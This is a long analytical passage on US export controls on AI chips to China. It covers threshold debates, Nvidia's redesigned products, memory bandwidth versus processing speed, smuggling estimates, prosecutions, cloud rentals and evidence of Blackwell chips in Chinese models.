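The old microprocessor threshold followed a list agreed on by Wassenaar's members, but the United States created the AI chip thresholds itself. When they appeared, the law firm Holland & Knight called them "unilateral" in *Commerce Department Rolls Out Measures To Strengthen Export Controls On China* (Mondaq, 2022).

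Critics of export limits usually cite satellites as a warning. In 1999, the United States moved commercial satellites onto its list of weapons. The European company Thales Alenia Space then sold satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and Congress allowed looser rules in 2013. In January 2025, SIA made a similar prediction about AI chips, saying the AI Diffusion Rule would cede strategic markets to competitors. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research institute, argued in November 2025 that lost Chinese sales would also reduce American research, because chipmakers pay for new designs out of current revenue.

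The limits could also hurt American sales of unrestricted chips. On December 3, 2024, four Chinese industry associations, including those for carmakers and internet companies, urged members to be cautious about buying American chips of any kind, WilmerHale reported. China accounted for 29% of world chip sales in 2023, according to SIA (2024), and AI chips were only part of that.

Defenders reply that the comparison with satellites fails because no European, Japanese or Korean company sells AI training chips at close to Nvidia's scale. Foreign factories that use American technology can't supply them either, since the foreign direct product rule covers those factories. The only serious rival is China's Huawei, and if it can't make enough chips, a buyer who is refused American chips ends up with less computing power. BIS also tried to limit Huawei's market by warning companies in May 2025 that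 using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules. MOFCOM replied that anyone who helped enforce this risked breaking Chinese law, according to Asia News Network's *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (2025).

The two sides disagree largely about facts, above all how many good chips China can make. Share movements on November 17 gave some support to both. Shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6% at their lowest that day, while shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%. Investors apparently expected the new rule to hurt Chinese AI and help Chinese chipmakers. Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, they would still have to judge how much lost business a given delay to Chinese AI is worth.

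### Rules that change overnight

A data center takes years to plan and pay for, and the rules have changed faster than that. A Malaysian company that planned one in January 2025 had to allow for the AI Diffusion Rule's national quota, which the Trump administration abandoned four months later. In November 2026, the company needed a license for every AI chip it imported and another to rent many of them to Chinese customers.

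Shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to data center construction, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, fell nearly 20% on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Singapore's government began asking American officials how the rule would work.

In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by a listed one, and six weeks later it suspended the extension for a year as part of the trade truce. It also withdrew a standing authorization from three chip companies operating in China, including units of Samsung and SK Hynix. MOFCOM condemned the withdrawal, but Samsung and SK Hynix had as much reason to object, because they had built their plants while American policy allowed it.

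Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, objects more to the confusion than to the speed. According to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*, he called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from its own rule by crediting other agencies, and said public quarrels between departments send mixed signals to businesses and allies.

BIS defends sudden changes by arguing that advance notice would set off a rush of orders. The argument has some merit, since Nvidia redesigned its chips for China to fit each published limit. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes", VOA reported. BIS also gave existing data centers 90 days, and it is taking comments until January 19, 2027, although the rule is already in force.

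The complaint about unpredictability is well founded, but it doesn't justify higher limits. The SAFE Chips Act would fix a low limit for 30 months, which would give companies a stable rule but block more sales. Businesses that want certainty may therefore disagree with those that want to sell to China.

### How a military control grew

In 2022, Jake Sullivan described American policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. A year later, a law firm titled its summary of the next round of rules *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Those rules extended the license requirement from China to more than 40 countries and from the fastest chips to weaker ones. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule applied it to the whole world. The European Commission protested the same day, saying that EU countries were "an economic opportunity for the US,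 not a security risk".

These critics think the growth shows that the policy no longer keeps to its original purpose. The charges on chip sales to China gave them another argument. When Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue, Padilla objected that export controls exist to protect national security, not to raise money. A fee doesn't make a chip less dangerous, so the government shouldn't have sold permission to export the H20 if it was a threat, and had no reason to restrict it if it was harmless.

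Defenders of the limits answer the objection about the countries better than the one about the fee. BIS added most of these countries to stop resale to China, and it presumes approval of license applications for many of their civilian buyers. Defenders also say the technology explains the rules' wider reach, because the same chip can train a chatbot or help design a missile.

Critics worry that the dual-use argument has no clear limit. Electricity, engineers and ordinary software also contribute to both chatbots and missiles, so dual use alone can't determine what a military control should cover. Supporters of the limits can reply that advanced chips are unusual because they are scarce, countable and made by a handful of companies. Those traits make chips easier to control than engineers, but they don't determine how much civilian activity a government may block to stop military activity.

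Returning to the 2003 arrangement would settle that question in favor of civilian trade. It would also bring back the problem of the Nanjing radar maker and make it harder to solve, because a supplier of AI chips would have to know what happened to every model trained on them. Neither the American critics nor Beijing has proposed a way to find this out.

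## Whether a speed figure captures what makes a chip useful

Total processing performance (TPP) measures only a chip's peak calculation speed, though most arguments about AI chip limits assume it measures what buyers want. A useful chip also needs enough memory to hold a model, a fast path to that memory and fast connections to other chips. A manufacturer can therefore reduce the one feature a rule limits and keep the rest.

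### Four Nvidia products built to fit

Nvidia has done this repeatedly for the Chinese market.

| Product | Limit it had to fit | What Nvidia reduced | What it kept | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | Connections below 600 gigabytes a second | Connections, from 600 to 400 | The A100's TPP of 4,992 and its memory | Dropped the connection test in October 2023 |
| H800 (2023) | The same | Connections, from 900 to 400, and 64-bit arithmetic | The H100's TPP of 15,832 and its memory | The same |
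| H20 (2024) | TPP below 2,400 and density below 3.2 | TPP, from 15,832 to 2,368 | Connections of 900 gigabytes a second, with more and faster memory | Required a license in April 2025 |
| RTX 4090D (2024) | TPP below 4,800, for a gaming card | TPP, from about 5,300 to 4,700 | The RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory | Set no new limit for it |

According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), the A800 and H800 contained essentially the same silicon as the chips they replaced. Slower connections alone were enough to get under the 2022 limit, so the cut to the H800's 64-bit arithmetic probably had more to do with the separate rule on supercomputers.

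Slower connections between chips were a modest handicap. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and arranged the work so the chips spent less time waiting for each other. When the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to such chips in 2023, it said it had learned that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones.

Nvidia cut much more from the H20, which used the H100's design but had only about 15% of its calculating speed. That put it 32 points below the TPP limit of 2,400. But the 2023 rule didn't limit memory, and the H20 had 96 gigabytes, compared with the H100's 80.

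The RTX 4090D has about 11% fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090, and Nvidia said it was about 5% slower in games. Nine 4090Ds have about the same total TPP as eight 4090s, so the rule was only a small obstacle to a buyer who wanted them for AI. A year later, Nvidia released an RTX 5090D with a TPP of about 4,750.

### Why writing text depends on memory

An AI model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write a token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and does a multiplication and an addition with each one. It has to read them all again for the next token, because each token depends on the one before.

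Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. Every token takes 140 billion operations. The table shows how long each step takes at the chip's peak rates when it serves one user.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Reading the weights | Calculating | Most tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 4,000 | 17.5 ms | 0.47 ms | 57 |
| H100 | 3,350 | 20.9 ms | 0.07 ms | 48 |
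| H200 | 4,800 | 14.6 ms | 0.07 ms | 69 |

All three chips spend nearly all their time waiting for data from memory. The H20 outperforms the H100 here, although its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's.

The result changes if the chip serves many users at once, because it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. With 256 users, the H20 needs 121 milliseconds of calculation per round and can write about 2,100 tokens a second in total. The H100 still needs only 18 milliseconds to calculate, less than it takes to read the weights, and can write about 12,200. For this model, calculation becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users on the H20 and 295 on the H100. (These figures ignore the memory that each user's conversation takes up.)

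Reading a prompt is like serving many users at once, because the chip already has all the words and can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) calculates that 16 H20s would need at least 256 milliseconds to read an 8,192-token prompt with a large DeepSeek model, while 16 H100s would need 38. Both figures assume the chips reach half their peak speed.

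Training also processes large amounts of text in parallel, so it depends mainly on calculation and on the connections between chips. TPP is therefore a reasonable first measure of a chip's value for training, which was BIS's main concern in 2023. The distinction between training and text generation has weakened since then. Companies now train models to reason by having them write many attempts at a problem and rewarding the good ones, so a training run can include a great deal of text generation.

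### The same TPP with different memory

According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Nvidia aimed the H200 at text generation. The chip has the same processor as the H100 but comes with 141 gigabytes of memory and 43% more memory bandwidth.

The extra capacity can matter more than the bandwidth. After loading the 70-gigabyte model, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left for users' conversations, and an H200 has 71. The H200 can therefore serve many more people at once, which makes better use of its calculating speed, but the extra memory does not affect its TPP.

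The difference is hard to measure because tests of the two chips often differ in other ways. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) compares a 700-watt H100 with a 600-watt version of the H200 that has a lower peak calculation rate, and warns that the two are not matched.

### What tests of the H20 found

Published results for DeepSeek's models allow a rough comparison of the H20 with faster chips. LMSYS, a group that develops software for running AI models, published the H20 and H100 results. *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports results for H20 servers at the Chinese company Ant Group, using 4,096-token prompts. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) covers a test on 12 servers of H100s with 2,000-token prompts. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives figures for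 DeepSeek's own H800 service, converted here from one chip to eight.

| Server with eight chips | Total TPP | Total memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Tokens read a second | Tokens written a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 18,944 | 32,000 | 16,500 | 5,700 |
| H800 | 126,656 | 26,800 | 32,200 | 14,800 |
| H100 | 126,656 | 26,800 | 52,300 | 22,300 |

The H100 server has 6.7 times the H20 server's TPP, but it processed input tokens only 3.2 times as fast and generated output tokens only 3.9 times as fast, so TPP overstated its lead. Memory bandwidth was a worse predictor of generation speed, because the H20 server has more bandwidth but generated tokens more slowly. Calculation speed still mattered because these systems served many users at once.

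The comparison is loose, partly because the H20s had longer prompts to process. The H800 and H100 servers have the same TPP and memory bandwidth, yet the H100s generated about 50% more output. One was a live service and the other a benchmark, and the H800's slower connections may also have contributed.

The H20 comes much closer to newer chips when it serves one user. *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (LMSYS, 2026) reports that one server with a 141-gigabyte version of the H20 generated 271 tokens a second for a single request. The figure reported for the B300 was 383.7, or 1.42 times as high, although a B300 has about 23 times the H20's TPP. LMSYS had tuned its software heavily for the H20, so the gap between the chips themselves may be wider.

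This is also true of some chips other than Nvidia's export models. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) found that Intel's Gaudi 2, which has less than half the H100's TPP, generated text at a comparable rate. The test used a small model with 8 billion weights and 64 requests at a time.

### The December 2024 control on memory

BIS had started to control memory by then, but only as a separate part. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips beside the processor, with thousands of connections between them. A Chinese company that designs its own AI processor needs these stacks too, and foreign companies made nearly all the good ones.

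In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to ECCN 3A090 as paragraph c. The agency reasoned that advanced AI models and supercomputers need this memory's capacity and bandwidth, and that such systems could help with military intelligence, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Exporters had to comply from December 31.

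The rule covers a memory stack if its bandwidth divided by its area is more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. A typical stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, moves about 819 gigabytes a second and has an area of roughly 120 square millimeters. Its ratio is about 6.8, more than three times the limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the limit generally seems to allow the older HBM2 standard and restrict everything newer.

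The paragraph doesn't apply to memory that the manufacturer has already packaged with a processor. Huawei therefore couldn't buy loose HBM3 stacks without a license, which made it harder to build a Chinese rival to the H20, but Nvidia could still sell H20s with 96 gigabytes of the same kind of memory attached. The exemption makes some sense if BIS cared most about who could manufacture AI chips, but not if it was worried about what a Chinese buyer could run.

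### The April 2025 license requirement

Four months later, on April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China and the other D:5 countries, or to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. On April 14, it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) disclosed to investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Fortune (2025) reported that it extended to AMD's MI308.

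The H20's TPP was still below the published limit, so the government had in effect decided that the limit measured the wrong thing. It acted on this by notifying companies, without changing the levels in 3A090.

The US government's stated reason for restricting sales of Nvidia's H20 to China was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, had argued that this was already happening. The group said Tencent's H20s were "very likely in breach" of the supercomputer rule and that the machine DeepSeek used to train V3 probably was too, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

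The claim about DeepSeek depends on which operations are counted. The rule's limit is 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second. An H800 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, so DeepSeek's 2,048 chips perform about 137,000 trillion, which is under the limit. The total is far over the limit if it includes a faster mode that shortens 32-bit numbers for AI work.

This time, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said, "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply," according to The Decoder. Few customers would have bought a Hopper chip with both slow calculation and slow memory. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter. The government let sales resume in July, so the requirement had little time to affect what Chinese companies could run.

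### Many slow chips in place of one fast one

A buyer who can't get fast chips can try to compensate by using more slow ones. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) cites Hunyuan-Large, a strong model that Tencent trained on H20s, as evidence that limits based on chip performance are futile. The paper puts the H20's performance at three quarters of the H100's, which is hard to reconcile with the 15% that their calculation speeds imply.

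By a rough estimate, training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large on H20s instead of H100s would take more chips and more power. The model uses 52 billion of its weights for each token, and Tencent trained it on about 7 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If chips reach 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 1,500 H100s could do this in about six weeks. Tencent would have needed 10,000 H20s to finish in the same time, and they would draw about 4 megawatts, compared with 1 megawatt for the H100s.

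So the limit made this model more expensive to train but didn't prevent it. *Whack-a-Chip* also argues that more efficient training software lets companies get around the TPP limit, and DeepSeek's work with the H800 supports this. But most such methods also help companies that have H100s, so although they can make a weaker chip sufficient for a particular model, they don't necessarily narrow the gap with competitors who have faster chips.

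BIS's limit on performance density makes such combinations more expensive. At the H100's density, Nvidia could have fitted the H20's TPP onto about 122 square millimeters and cut several times as many chips from each wafer. The density limit made that impossible, so the H20 uses the H100's full 814 square millimeters for 15% of the performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated that a dollar spent on B300s buys 5.16 times as much TPP as a dollar spent on H20s. (For the H200, the ratio is 2.57.)

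Density doesn't include memory, however. The 6.7 H20s that match one H100's TPP have about eight times its memory bandwidth. A company that mainly wants to run models for a few users at a time may be better off with the H20s.

Combining chips also has technical limits. Liu estimated how fast, at best, 16 H20s could generate one token for a single user of a large DeepSeek model. Reading the weights would take only 0.6 milliseconds, but the chips would have to exchange results 122 times, at about 33 microseconds each, which adds 4 milliseconds. More chips wouldn't help, because most of the delay comes from starting each exchange. Better software can reduce that delay.

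Huawei has gone furthest with this approach. Its CloudMatrix384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips. Their total TPP is about 4.8 million, nearly twice that of an Nvidia rack with 72 B200s, but the system reportedly uses about four times as much electricity. The density limit can't prevent this, because Huawei doesn't need an American license to sell its own chips in China.

### The same test for the 5-gigaflop limit

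By this standard, the old limit is much worse than TPP. The Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer that cost $35 in 2019, reaches about 10 gigaflops in tests. A figure that puts this computer in the same class as a server processor is almost useless as a measure of military value.

Whether the speed figure captures a chip's usefulness matters less here than it would for an AI chip, because the figure only determines which sales an exporter has to check for military buyers. If BIS had kept the same figure as a limit on all sales to China, the rule would now block nearly every phone and laptop.

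A low speed threshold has an advantage because weapons often don't need fast chips. One commenter on the 2022 AI chip rule cited research showing that China's military systems mostly use older, simpler chips made in China. BIS acknowledged that this could be true of some weapons, but said advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons. If the threshold for a military control rose with the speed of new PCs, the control would gradually stop covering the processors used in ordinary radars and missiles.

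### Proposals for better measures

Export rules could limit memory bandwidth as well as TPP. BIS did this in January 2026 when it set the terms for H200 sales, and the SAFE Chips Act would write a lower bandwidth limit into law. Both limits are too high to restrict the H20, but a limit below 4,000 gigabytes a second would have done so. A bandwidth limit would also go out of date more slowly than a TPP limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while their 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years.

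But peak bandwidth can mislead as badly as peak speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured how fast several chips generated text for one user, running models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The H100 reached only 19% to 31% of the speed its bandwidth should allow, while the much cheaper L4 reached 35% to 81%. In one test, the H100 had eleven times the L4's bandwidth but was less than four times as fast.

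A bandwidth limit also gives chipmakers a new reason to move memory onto the processor. BIS counts the bandwidth of DRAM, the usual type of working memory. The American company Groq built a chip that keeps a model's weights in 230 megabytes of memory on the processor, which it can read at about 80,000 gigabytes a second. That is more than 12 times the January limit, but none of it counts because the memory is not DRAM. A large model needs hundreds of these chips because each holds so little, though a buyer may accept that.

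Export rules could also limit a chip's internal design. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched for designs that comply with the rules and still run language models well. Their best designs processed prompts 4% faster and generated text 27% faster than a restricted chip. They found that combining speed figures with design limits predicted performance much better than peak speed alone, with a spread of results up to 42.4 times narrower. They also propose using such limits to define gaming chips that are inherently poor at AI, so that BIS wouldn't have to rely on how a company markets a card.

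These results depend on the kinds of model the researchers tested. A rule written around today's language models could miss a chip that suits the next kind, and manufacturers would use the same methods to look for gaps in it. BIS would also need more confidential design data, which is one reason it rejected more complicated formulas for computers in 2006.

Regulators could test chips on real work by having a laboratory run standard models on them. The January rule already requires a laboratory to check each shipment's specifications. Such tests would measure what buyers care about, but the results would depend on the task. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Nvidia's L40S beat the H100 at generating text with a small model in 32-bit arithmetic, even though the H100 has more than twice the memory bandwidth, because the task was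 too small to use the H100's full capacity. A manufacturer could also lower a chip's score by submitting it with poor software, then improve the software after the sale. For now, BIS collects some specifications that it does not limit, such as peak power, and applicants must explain any changes since the chip's launch.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the export rules assume someone can stop restricted buyers from combining slower chips, but don't provide a way to do it. The paper argues for building mechanisms into the chips themselves. For example, a chip could be designed to connect to no more than a set number of others, which would restrict large training clusters without affecting small systems. This would address the combining of chips more directly than any speed figure. But millions of chips already in use have no such mechanism, and Chinese buyers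 would have one more reason to prefer Huawei. The mechanism would also have to withstand tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip and years to work on it.

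## Whether restricted chips and their computing power stay out of reach

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China. Chinese companies were also renting such chips abroad, and American processors kept turning up in Chinese military orders and Russian weapons. The evidence is very uneven. A plea deal in Houston accounts for 1,776 chips, while the largest estimates depend on guesses about unobserved trade.

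### Estimates of smuggling

In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.3. The 660,000 figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and is 13 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a country such as India buy in ordinary sales over three years.

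Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up public allegations of chips leaving legal supply chains, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total to allow for false reports and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for unreported smuggling, and got about 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles in a year, which gave about 700,000.

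Both calculations rely on very uncertain estimates. Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is detected, so Epoch AI used detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud to estimate about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. If 150,000 H100-equivalents of the reported diversion really reached China, the total smuggled would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. The seller count is also uncertain, because the assumed volume of a single seller ranges from 204 to 12,000 chips a year.

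| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modeled its count of sellers on the CNAS method. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

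For part of its evidence, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for separate cards about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

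Trade statistics offer a check on smuggling that doesn't depend on sellers or informants. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling the chips is legal in China, so importers there have little reason to hide them from customs, while exporters in other countries have strong reason to do so. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling. But China records imports by country of origin, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore can appear in China's imports from Malaysia without appearing in Malaysia's exports to China.

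Individual shipment records are more reliable but show far smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian figures. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs stopped 72 servers worth $13 million at the airport in June 2026.

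Demand seems to rise when the rules tighten. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had been sold in China in the three months after the US government halted H20 sales in April 2025. The newspaper cited sales contracts and company documents. The B200 was among the chips on sale.

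### What prosecutors have charged and proved

The largest criminal case concerns people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California server maker that is not itself a defendant. The Department of Justice alleges that they sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that posed as the final user, and that at least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

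Willy Sun, a contractor and one of the three people charged, pleaded guilty in November 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. The third, Steven Chang, remains at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

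| Case | Scale | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, New York | $2.5 billion of servers, at least $510 million of it allegedly sent to China in spring 2025 | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | Over $300 million of servers | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Hao Global, Houston | $160 million of chips exported or attempted | Guilty pleas by the company and its owner |
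| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s exported, and 50 H200s stopped | Charges filed in November 2025 |

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) adds these four cases up to about $974 million, but that total combines servers that allegedly reached China, attempted exports and, for Tampa, $3.89 million in payments. In the Houston case, the 1,776 H100s that prosecutors believe reached China were worth about $53 million at $30,000 a chip, a third of that case's headline figure.

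Supermicro also accounts for half of the reported diversion in Epoch AI's database. Another 39% comes from Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Epoch AI relied on Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips aren't necessarily in China, and Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of them were. Sun's plea makes the Supermicro allegation much stronger, but it doesn't establish that the whole $2.5 billion reached China or that Liaw is guilty.

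In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Of those servers, 74 allegedly entered China. At the usual eight chips per server, they would hold 592 B300s.

### Chips rented abroad

None of these estimates includes chips abroad that Chinese customers use over a network, which may matter as much. About 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 are available for anyone to rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* Renting 7% of those would give Chinese companies about as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered.

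No public count of these rentals exists, but reporters have documented several large ones. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data so they could train AI models on Nvidia chips in data centers there, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025). Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. That November, the Journal reported that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a data center in Jakarta.

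The largest reported project, for ByteDance, involved about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. If the chips are B200s, their combined TPP is about 1.3 billion, 108 times the level at which the November 2026 rule requires a license.

American companies also rent computing power to Chinese customers, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* points to a recent deal between Oracle and Tencent. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

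Most of these rentals were probably legal at the time, although BIS now says that some already needed a license, so they do little to show that companies were breaking the limits. They are good evidence that the limits, as most companies understood them, didn't keep the computing power away from China.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* had earlier put the number of chips at several thousand. Neither report included evidence that outsiders could check.

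Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published evidence on November 12 that Chinese AI developers have used restricted chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes traces of the chips in the models.

Before training starts, a computer fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers. The usual software, PyTorch, calculates them from a single starting number, the seed, and shares the work among all the threads (parallel streams of calculation) that the chip can run at once. Chips have different numbers of processor cores, and each core runs 2,048 threads:

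- Hopper chips such as the H100 have 132 cores, which gives 270,336 threads.
- The B200 and B300 have 148 cores, which gives 303,104 threads.
- The GB200 and GB300 have 152 cores, which gives 311,296 threads.

The same seed therefore puts the same numbers in different places on different chips, just as the same shuffled deck gives players different hands if it is dealt to four people instead of three.

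Training changes nearly all of a model's weights, but a few stay close to their initial values. A model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and if a token never appears in the training text, its row may barely change. DePue's team took such rows from published models and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for one that reproduced them.

Six models released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips: two from DeepSeek, two from Moonshot AI, and one each from MiniMax and Ant Group. Earlier models from all four companies matched Hopper chips. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper chips.

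The researchers ran the calculation on a real B300 and reproduced 445 of 469 rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit, according to the Russian-language report *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). An H100 reproduced none of them. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 matched all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. With so many combinations to try, luck alone should produce a best match of about 8 standard deviations, but the weakest result that Unemployment Labs reported was 20. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

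A specially configured AMD chip could produce the same pattern, but the researchers ruled that out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and think it very unlikely for the other five. The United States restricts that chip too, so the companies would still have used restricted hardware.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the models were trained on the same chips they were started on. Setting the initial weights is a tiny part of the work, so a company could in principle do it on one Blackwell server and train the model on other hardware. The 24 known cases make this less likely, because developers normally start a model on the machines that will train it. Training on Blackwell best explains the traces, but they don't prove it happened.

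The traces also don't show where the chips were. Chips smuggled to Inner Mongolia and chips rented in Malaysia would leave the same pattern, so the study supports the US official's claim about the hardware but not about its location. The traces would fit either of the accusations that the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios made against Moonshot in July 2026, as reported in Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*: that it obtained GB300 servers and that it used others in Thailand.

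The researchers' best estimates of the number of chips range from 500–600 Blackwells for MiniMax's model to 2,000–3,000 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The five separate training runs total 6,600–9,250 chips, compared with about 12,000 in early coverage. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* notes that the researchers aren't confident in these numbers, which depend on how long each run lasted and how efficiently it used the chips.

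The five runs would need roughly 15,000 to 21,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025, so smuggled chips alone could have supplied them. If the companies rented the chips instead, each run would now require a license, since even 500 B200s exceed the November 2026 limit.

### US chips in Chinese military purchases

The clearest evidence of military buying comes from China's procurement notices. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined thousands of notices from 2020 and identified 97 individual AI chips in orders by military units and state-owned defense companies. American companies, including Nvidia, Xilinx and Intel, had designed nearly all of these chips. The orders came before the AI chip limits, but the military-user rules already applied.

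Chinese buyers continued to purchase restricted chips after October 2022. In tender documents that Reuters reviewed in January 2024, a military unit in Wuxi requested three A100s and later one H100. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which has close ties to the armed forces and was already on the Entity List, bought six A100s in 2023. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, and C4ADS found that most of these buyers had links to the government and the defense industry.

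These quantities are tiny compared with the smuggling estimates. The military may need few such chips, or it may not advertise its larger orders. The notices also wouldn't show a civilian company using its own machines to train a model for the army. They do show that the limits haven't stopped buyers with military ties from getting restricted chips in small numbers.

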